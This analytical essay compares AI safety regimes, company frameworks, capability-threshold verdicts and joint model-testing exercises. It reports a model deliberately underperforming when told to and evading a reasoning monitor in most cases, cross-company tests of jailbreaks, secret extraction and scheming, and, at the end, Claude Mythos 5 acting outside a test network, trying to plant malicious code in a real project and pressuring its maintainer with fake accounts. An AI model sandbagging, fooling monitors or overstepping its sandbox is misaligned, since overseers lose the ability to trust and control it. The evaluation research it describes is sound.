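Birch could still face a legal challenge. California law requires thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. The Attorney General might argue that Birch's threshold doesn't identify such models, or that Birch misled the public by describing Heron as low-risk. It is unclear whether these arguments would succeed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of company frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) wrote that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear".

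If the law instead set a shared standard, such as requiring safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, Alder and Birch would get the same result for the same model, apart from errors in testing. Compliance would then depend on Heron rather than mostly on the company, as it does when each company must follow its own framework.

Facts about a company can still carry over from one regime to another. A developer that complies with SB 53 will probably comply with the RAISE Act, because the same staff can satisfy both with much the same document. This common cause could produce a high rate of agreement between regulators. But knowing that Birch complied in California wouldn't help anyone predict whether Heron would stay below Alder's threshold.

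The EU Code lies between the two kinds of duty, because developers follow the same testing rules but set their own limits on acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers must set these limits in advance, so they can't loosen them to suit a particular release. Under the Code, Alder and Birch would have to test Heron with similar rigour and would probably find the same abilities, but they could still reach opposite verdicts because their limits could differ.

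Enforcement could change that. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, requires developers to justify their criteria and include a safety margin, and states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. If the AI Office regularly rejected lenient criteria, developers would in effect come to share an unwritten limit.

### Whether one regime accepts another

None of the three regimes treats compliance with another as sufficient. Both state laws describe their duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, so meeting one duty doesn't remove another. The only exception covers incident reports, not thresholds, safeguards or frameworks. Each state may designate a federal rule that is at least about as strict as its own, and a developer that reports under that rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty.

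The Code is slightly more flexible, because its signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover the same provisions. The state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A widely adopted standard could therefore make all three sets of documents more alike, without necessarily making their limits stricter.

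Developers will probably remain subject to several overlapping sets of rules, even if Congress passes one of the main AI bills before it. California's law does not apply where federal law overrides it, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, reports that none of the three main bills before Congress in early December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

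Companies and regulators can reduce duplicated work with a crosswalk, a table that matches the clauses of two standards. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Index includes an unofficial crosswalk that matches its indicators with provisions of the EU Code, SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. The Institute gave its graders the crosswalk as background and told them that the table set no grading thresholds.

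Matching clauses can hide large differences. A crosswalk would pair the Code's requirement for independent evaluation with California's clause on using third parties. But the Code requires most developers to have outside tests done, while California's law requires them to explain their approach, which on a literal reading could be to do very little. A crosswalk would also pair the two clauses on thresholds, although both leave the number to the developer. It could match 19 of 20 clauses and miss the one that determines whether Heron goes on sale.

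Even a perfect match between two regimes' requirements shows only that both require a test. Two testers can follow the same clause but use different questions, amounts of computation and cut-offs. Finding out whether their results agree requires running both tests on the same models, as government institutes have tried to do in joint exercises.

The Code has one formal rule for extending a pass, but it applies only from one model to another under the same regime. For a given danger, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if three conditions hold: the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm; the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin; and the developer knows of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that would materially raise the risk. The developer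 can then skip outside evaluation for that danger.

As with thresholds, the reasoning is that a weaker model should pass where a stronger one did. But the second pass can be no more reliable than the first, and the first may not have involved a full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessment work it skipped.

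### Two outside scorecards

Independent organisations also grade the companies, which allows a small test of whether different assessors agree. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

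All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to predict what the companies will do. If outsiders can't use a company's framework to predict that company's own verdict on a model, the framework gives them little basis for predicting another company's verdict.

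The Future of Life Institute grades more broadly. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including whistleblowing, lobbying and military work. Seven outside experts read evidence gathered up to June 3 and gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged the grades. One area, Current Harms, includes models' scores on HELM Safety and other benchmarks, along with safety incidents, privacy and military use.

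| Company | Overall | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | C− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Only five companies appear in both scorecards, because Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework. The Index ranks the five in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, both overall and on their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first, but two unrelated rankings of five companies would agree on first place one time in five. If two rankings agree on first place, their rank correlation can be as low as 0, when the other four companies are in reverse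 order, or as high as 1.

An identical ranking of all five companies would be much less likely by chance, at one in 120, but the graders are not independent. The Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts do the scoring. The two scorecards also cover different documents in some cases, because Anthropic rewrote its framework between them. Rankings can shift quickly even under one assessor. Between the Index's previous edition, in winter 2025, and this one, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Among the five companies on both scorecards, this swapped the last two places, giving a correlation of 0.9 between the editions.

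The Index also allows a comparison between companies' grades for Safety Frameworks, which cover what they write, and for Current Harms, which partly reflect how their models behave. Across all nine companies, the two sets of grades have a rank correlation of about 0.74, but the three leading companies account for nearly all of it. Among the other six, the correlation is about 0.06. Alibaba has no published framework, yet the Institute describes its benchmark results as better than expected, while xAI has a framework and gets an F for Current Harms. Six companies with such coarse grades are too few to establish that the two areas are unrelated, but the comparison does show that a correlation of 0.74 can come from a few companies that do well in both.

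Neither scorecard grades individual models. Stelling and colleagues grade documents, and they warn that written commitments may not match what companies do. The Index grades companies, mostly on their practices. Companies with better grades may even be more likely to fail a check, if failing means being unable to rule out a dangerous capability. The top three companies in the Index are the three that could not rule out biological-weapons risks from their new models in 2025. DeepSeek, which got an F, had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose its companies in April 2026, so its models may well have stayed below capability thresholds that the models of better-graded companies reached.

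## What the companies' published verdicts show

Written thresholds show how two frameworks' verdicts should correspond. Companies publish their actual verdicts in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their abilities, tests and safeguards, and in longer risk reports. A company may still release a model that has crossed a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after the model had crossed one, because the company judged the safeguards adequate.

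Companies state their verdicts in different forms. In May 2025 Anthropic announced which set of protections each new model would have, releasing Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard (ASL-3) and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, the ordinary level. OpenAI gives each model a level for each danger, in documents such as its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google states its findings on automated AI research in plain sentences in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the verdicts on the latest OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, taking them from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

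| Date | Model | Danger | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Level requiring ASL-3 | Could not be ruled out |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | All dangers covered | Level requiring ASL-4 | Not crossed |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | All dangers covered | Level requiring ASL-3 | Ordinary protections kept |
| During 2025 | New OpenAI and Google DeepMind models | Biological weapons | Level requiring stronger protections | Could not be ruled out |
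| By August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyberattack | High | Crossed, but not Critical |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | Critical | Could not be ruled out |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattack | Critical | Crossed |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons | High | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical weapons | Critical | Not crossed |
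| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Not crossed |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Automated AI research | Overall assessment | No significant end-to-end acceleration |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Cyberattack | Critical | Crossed |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Biological and chemical weapons | High | "Meet" the threshold |
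| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | AI self-improvement | High | Crossed |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | AI self-improvement | High | Not crossed |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which still had no full published frameworks in mid-2026, have no verdicts to compare.

### Crossed, or treated as crossed

Anthropic designed ASL-3 for a model that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use such weapons, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not certain Opus 4 could do this but had not ruled it out. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was confused about the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic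 treats as if it had. The same discussion quotes Anthropic's explanation that the protections were a "precautionary and provisional action" and that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold.

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold is a claim about the model, but a precaution also depends on how much doubt the company will tolerate. This matters for prediction. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and identical thresholds, and each estimates a 20% chance that its model has crossed. If one adds protections when the chance exceeds 10% and the other waits until it exceeds 50%, only the first will add them, even though the companies agree about what the models can do.

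On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. As a precaution, it was already isolating its test environments, encrypting the model more strongly and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules. On September 3, it announced that Astra had reached Critical. Many of the protections were in place by then, so outsiders learned more from the finding about Astra's abilities than about how OpenAI would handle the model internally.

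The evidence for that finding came largely from supervised trials on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but didn't suggest where to look. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used web browser, though the experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial, it found unknown flaws in the core of an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

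Even so, the finding required judgment. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of Critical through attacks on "many" hardened real-world systems, but the trials OpenAI describes covered a browser and an operating system. In tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Another company with the same definition and results might have stopped at "cannot rule out".

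For biology, OpenAI's wording is less consistent. The summary of its verdicts on Astra says that the model reaches the High level, but the detailed section says that OpenAI is treating it as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people may change the conclusion. A researcher who relied on the summary would record this precaution as a finding. The November summary says that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol "meet" the High threshold, but given the inconsistency in September, that word alone is weak evidence that OpenAI had settled the matter.

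OpenAI based the September biology verdict partly on four tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the High level. Three thresholds are set at about the 80th percentile of experts' scores. The fourth, for tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down), is based on the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
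|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra is above the threshold on two tests if refusals count as wrong, and on three if they count as correct. OpenAI counts them as correct because a model that refuses may well know the answer. Astra's two scores on the 60-question tacit-knowledge test correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, excludes refused questions, which would give a score of 38 out of 44, or 86%, again above the threshold.

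Both protocol tests require a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, but they give opposite results under either rule. If one company's framework used published protocols and another's used unpublished ones, Astra would pass the first company's test and fail the second's. OpenAI believes two of the three tests Astra exceeded may be saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart, and is considering retiring those two tests.

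Verdicts of "not crossed" also have weaknesses. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical for biology because it missed the indicative threshold on all four tests for that level. Astra came closest on predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results and the threshold was 0.600. But OpenAI introduced three of the four tests in the same system card as the verdict. It set their thresholds partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

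A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when told to, but is no evidence that it did so on the threshold tests. Still, a verdict of "crossed" is firmer than one of "not crossed", because a model that produces a working attack must be able to write one, while a model that fails to might be hiding the ability.

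Only one precautionary rating in the table, the one for Astra's cyber abilities, became a clear finding. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its models had been approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025. In September 2026, it still described its biology rating as a precaution, even though its model was much stronger by then.

### Whether similar models got similar verdicts

The companies' verdicts matched most clearly on biology in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reached the verdict "could not be ruled out." Their written thresholds were also similar, so this agreement would be expected if the frameworks were measuring much the same thing.

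We would also expect the three companies' verdicts to agree if none of them could measure the danger well. A company can conclude that a danger "could not be ruled out" because it lacks good evidence, and all three had to judge how much their models could help with biological weapons from question sets and small studies. A verdict that every leading model gets also has little predictive value.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, under the same rules, but gave it only ordinary protections. Anthropic's framework therefore led to different results for two models of the same generation. Finding out whether OpenAI's results would differ in the same way would require running OpenAI's process on both Claude models.

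For automated AI research, the verdicts from autumn 2026 look different but may not conflict. In September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra below its High threshold. Astra had solved 78% of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days, but this was short of the indicative threshold. In October Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components were becoming automated with humans still involved. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High.

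Both companies could be right even if Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra were equally capable. A model that automates some parts of research work could be as useful as a good engineering assistant, which is enough for OpenAI's High level. It might still speed up research as a whole very little, because experiments take time and computing power is scarce. Each company's verdict would then also be true of the other's model.

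For the same reason, the match between OpenAI's verdict in September and Google's in October is weaker than it appears. Both were negative, but a negative result on OpenAI's relatively low threshold gives more information about a model than a finding that research as a whole has not accelerated.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google gave a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders first in late October. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattack the month before. Google's release decision doesn't establish that it reached a similar verdict, because a company might give defenders a head start whether a model had crossed a threshold, was close to one, or had merely improved a good deal.

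OpenAI's verdicts can be compared more closely because the company used the same published definitions throughout. Its cyber verdict rose from High for GPT-5.6 Sol to Critical for Astra. Astra also did better in Irregular's tests, solving 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, while Sol solved 6. In biology, OpenAI kept its High safeguards, and the outside results were mixed. Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen on a virology test, scored about the same as Sol on a test about human pathogens, and did six points worse on another. For the next model, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) again describes mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change", and OpenAI's biology verdict stayed at High.

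OpenAI's verdicts changed where measured ability changed sharply and otherwise stayed the same. This is modest evidence that the verdicts track what models can do rather than simply rising with each release. It isn't fully independent, because the outside testers gave OpenAI their results before release, which could have influenced the verdicts. It also covers only one company.

### One cyberattack test for two companies' models

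Comparing companies requires a test that neither of them owns, and the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network comes close. Anterola and colleagues collected results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The table adds each maker's cyber verdict and an exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with the number of complete runs.

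| Model | Release | Average steps | Complete runs | 95% interval for success rate | Maker's cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% | None, no threshold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | None, no threshold |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | Below Critical |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Below Critical |
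| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | None, no threshold |

Mythos Preview, the model with the most complete runs, has no formal cyber verdict because Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. Treating the missing verdict as a pass would imply that Mythos Preview was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, but the range results don't support that conclusion.

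Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for each of the three models with no complete runs, but ten runs are too few to establish that. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is also uncertain. If both had the same true success rate, a difference at least as large as 2 versus 6 complete runs, in either direction, would occur about 17% of the time. The two models also averaged the same number of steps, so they may be closer in ability than their complete runs suggest. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is much more certain, since one that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

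The UK institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 runs, and a later evaluation found 6. Chance could easily explain the change, since two sets of ten runs by an unchanged model would differ by 3 or more in over a third of cases. Changes in the test conditions could also have contributed.

With more runs, the same proportions could give intervals that do not overlap. If GPT-5.5 had completed 6 of 30 runs and Mythos Preview 18 of 30, the intervals would be 8–39% and 41–77%.

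The lowest threshold Anterola and colleagues propose, at least one complete run, is in effect a single rule applied to both companies' models. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview cross it, and the other three models do not. There is no official verdict on Anthropic's models to compare with this result, and only a partial one on OpenAI's. In August 2026 OpenAI described its models before Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at High. By that description, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 had the same rating, although only GPT-5.5 crosses the proposed threshold.

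This is weak evidence of disagreement. If the two models had equal success rates, a gap at least as large as 0 against 2 would occur nearly half the time. A company could reasonably give both the same rating, and another ten runs of either model could easily reverse its result under the shared rule.

The range also measures only part of what the companies' thresholds cover. It tests whether a model can carry an intrusion through a network from start to finish, but a model can also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and building attacks on them. These abilities do not always improve together. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, but found its advantage in discovering flaws less clear. A ranking based on complete runs might therefore differ from one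 based on the skills that led OpenAI to call Astra Critical.

Even so, the range is easier to interpret than scores companies produce with their own set-ups. For example, on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using its own software around the model. The best success rate Anterola and colleagues cite for the full public set of 1,507 tasks is about 20%. The models, tasks and software all differ, so nobody can tell from the two numbers how much of the gap is due to the models' ability.

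### Models and frameworks that change together

Each company applies its framework mostly to its own models. If OpenAI reports that its model crossed a threshold and Google reports that its model did not, the difference may come from the models or from the frameworks, and the verdicts alone cannot show which.

Suppose a model's ability and a threshold can be measured on the same scale, and a company announces that the model has crossed the threshold whenever its ability is at least that high. Two different situations can then produce identical announcements.

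| | Company A's model | Company A's threshold | Company B's model | Company B's threshold | Announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models differ | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | A crossed, B not crossed |
| Frameworks differ | 60 | 55 | 60 | 65 | A crossed, B not crossed |

In the first situation, the frameworks agree perfectly, so both companies would reach the same verdict on each model. In the second, the models are equally capable, but the companies would disagree about both. More verdicts of the same kind would not help distinguish the two situations, because each shows only whether a company's model is above or below that company's own threshold.

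Agreement between verdicts is just as ambiguous. If companies A and B both announce that their models crossed a threshold, B might have a stronger model and a higher threshold, and might have passed A's model. The matching biology verdicts of 2025 could be explained this way.

Comparing a company's verdicts over time avoids part of the problem, but only while its rules stay the same. Anthropic judged Opus 4 under a version of its framework that it has since rewritten. OpenAI kept its definitions but replaced many of the tests. For cyberattack, it retired the two benchmarks it had used to assess the High level, because models had become too good at them, and added new ones for Critical. The change of tests could in principle explain some of the difference between its verdicts on Sol and Astra, but Irregular's results for the two models make it unlikely that it explains most of the difference.

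To tell whether verdicts differ because of the models or the frameworks, researchers need either several frameworks' verdicts on the same model or one framework's verdicts on several companies' models. Anterola and colleagues' rule provides the second kind of evidence for one type of cyberattack and two companies' models. Extending it to other dangers would require testers who have access to models they did not build and enough time to run more than ten trials.

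## What happened when several testers examined the same models

In a few exercises, more than one tester has examined the same models, so differences between the models cannot explain differences in the results. The testers compared scores and explanations, mostly about how models behave. None of these exercises produced verdicts from two frameworks on the same model, but their records show how disagreements arise.

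Testers can disagree for three reasons. Suppose two laboratories check whether the hypothetical model Heron refuses harmful requests. They may ask different questions. For example, one may ask outright how to launder money, while the other asks how criminals used to do it. They may also ask the same questions with a different set-up, such as software in one laboratory that cuts off long answers before Heron refuses. Or they may score identical answers differently because only one of them counts a vague answer as a refusal. A disagreement caused by the questions may reveal a real weakness in Heron. One caused by the set-up is often a fixable mistake, and one caused by the scoring is partly about what should count as safe.

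### Two companies test each other's models

In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both Claude models, along with o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which can work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

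Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe only the models' trained behaviour, not the protected products that customers use. OpenAI also said it was exploring what models might attempt, without full threat modelling or estimates of how likely the behaviour was in the real world.

| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
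|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Users try to extract a password from the model's hidden instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 |
| Obeying the developer over the user | Conversations that push the model to break its instructions | Claude models slightly ahead of o3, and further ahead of the rest |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker |
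| Avoiding false statements | Factual questions, with no web search | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming, such as breaking a promise and lying about it | 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

The two companies' tests agreed most closely on o3. It did well on most of OpenAI's tests, and Techzine reports that it was also the most robust of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* adds that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 susceptible to misuse. This agreement is better evidence than two runs of one test, because the companies wrote their questions separately. But there were only six models, and the agreement may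 come largely from whether a model reasons before answering. If so, it provides little evidence about how two reasoning models compare.

OpenAI's jailbreak test did not predict how o4-mini would do on Anthropic's tests. The model was strongly robust to jailbreaks, about level with o3, but on Anthropic's tests it was more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, as were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both results can be right, since a model may recognise a disguised request in a single message and still go along with a simulated user over the course of a scenario.

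Even within a single test, the mix of questions can decide which model scores higher. OpenAI told models to act as a mathematics tutor who guides students without giving away the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Sonnet 4 and o3 performed best, but they failed on different prompts. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to pity or authority, such as a message from a "program director", but tended to accept claims that the tutoring rules had changed. o3 resisted those claims but tended to give in to appeals to pity or authority.

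Suppose Sonnet 4 resists 95% of prompts that appeal to authority or pity and 75% of prompts that claim the rules have changed, while o3 does the reverse. If four-fifths of a test's prompts appeal to authority or pity and the rest claim the rules have changed, Sonnet 4 scores 91% and o3 scores 79%. If the proportions are reversed, so are the scores. With a pass mark of 85%, only Sonnet 4 would pass the first test and only o3 would pass the second.

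Where the questions came from matters for the same reason. In the test on obeying the developer, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human attackers had found by working against particular OpenAI models. These prompts hit OpenAI's weak points more often than Anthropic's, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. OpenAI had also developed nearly all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models on those scenarios.

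A tester's unfamiliarity with a model can also distort the results. OpenAI wrote that exact comparisons were hard to do fairly because of differences in access and its deeper knowledge of its own models. In the tutor test, it left out the "developer message", a separate channel for instructions that its own models have and Claude lacks. When it put the message back, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving the message out makes the comparison fairer but understates how well OpenAI's models follow instructions in ordinary use.

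In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations to test for harmful behaviour by AI agents, using models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic itself (Anthropic, 2026). Because only one company designed the tests, this exercise, unlike the one in 2025, cannot show whether two testers agree.

### Same questions, different scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a pilot in October and November 2024 in which teams from government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama, so they used well-known public benchmarks that the model was already good at.

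On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Singapore's score was still 89.9%, more than five points below the highest of the three. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text it let the model write.

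| Team | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, final result | SQuAD2.0 score | SQuAD2.0 set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

Singapore's testers at first recorded about ten wrong answers in every hundred, but more than six of those disappeared when the team corrected its software. Before the correction, Llama would have failed a test with a 92% pass mark in Singapore and passed it in London and Washington. Someone who saw only those three results might have concluded that Singapore had a stricter framework.

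On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams deliberately used different prompts to see how much the choice would matter. Their scores differed by up to 9.4 points, and this difference was not caused by a bug. The American team had put more work into getting the model to perform well, and it scored higher. Because several things differed at once, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the reasoning and how much from the instructions.

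When a test measures a dangerous ability, that extra effort could change whether a model passes. If SQuAD2.0 measured skill at planning cyberattacks and the capability threshold were 80, only the American team would report that Llama had crossed it. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for testers to match a realistic attacker's effort, so the American score would be the relevant one unless a better prompt produced a higher score.

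The institutes proposed agreeing on methods before testing begins, including by preregistering experiments. They also suggested reporting the range of scores a model gets under different prompts. A range represents the results more faithfully than a single number, but a framework with a threshold still needs a rule for which end of the range counts.

In the pilot, the American team also ran a general knowledge test in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the team had written the model's reasoning examples in English for every language, so the test may have understated Llama's ability in the other languages.

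The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested the safety of two openly available models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams gave the models translated prompts, and both people and an AI scorer graded the answers. The effectiveness of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI scorer both varied with the language and the type of harm. A low score from the AI scorer in Telugu could therefore mean that the model is less safe in Telugu or that the scorer grades Telugu answers inaccurately. Human graders who know the language can tell which is the case.

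The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The teams again focused on method. With agents, the effects of small differences in set-up can build up from step to step. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time. If a clumsier tool lowers that chance to 90%, the agent completes the task only about 35% of the time. Two testers of the same model could therefore report very different abilities because of a difference in tools that neither mentioned.

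### Same answers, different readings

Testers looking at the same answers must still interpret them. On the jailbreak test, an AI scorer rated how harmful each reply was, and the Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that scoring errors caused most of the gap.

One of the prompts came from a landlord who wanted to turn away families and disabled people without appearing to break the law. Sonnet 4 refused, and the scorer marked this as a success. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and said the landlord must apply them to everyone. The scorer marked this as a failure, although Opus 4 had not helped the landlord discriminate. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models, because the scorer tended to miss polite or indirect refusals. Models trained to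 redirect people gently will do worse with such a scorer than models trained to refuse flatly.

The choice of metric probably made the errors look larger. OpenAI reported how well each model did on the 10% of attempts that produced the most harmful replies. If a model gives 1,200 harmless replies and the scorer wrongly marks 36 as completely harmful, the model scores 0.97 over all the replies but only 0.70 over the worst 120, which include all 36 errors. Measuring the worst cases is sensible because an attacker needs only one success, but it also concentrates the scorer's mistakes.

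Two frameworks could score the same answers to factual questions correctly and still favour different models. On one set of questions, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers, but the Claude models refused far more often. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while a bold one answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A framework that limits false statements would favour the cautious model, and one that requires useful answers would favour the bold one.

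### Two accounts of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and some of them took actions against real people and organisations outside it. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute has found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the institute itself counted ten in 122 runs across several models, including one of OpenAI's, which is consistent with Anthropic's count.

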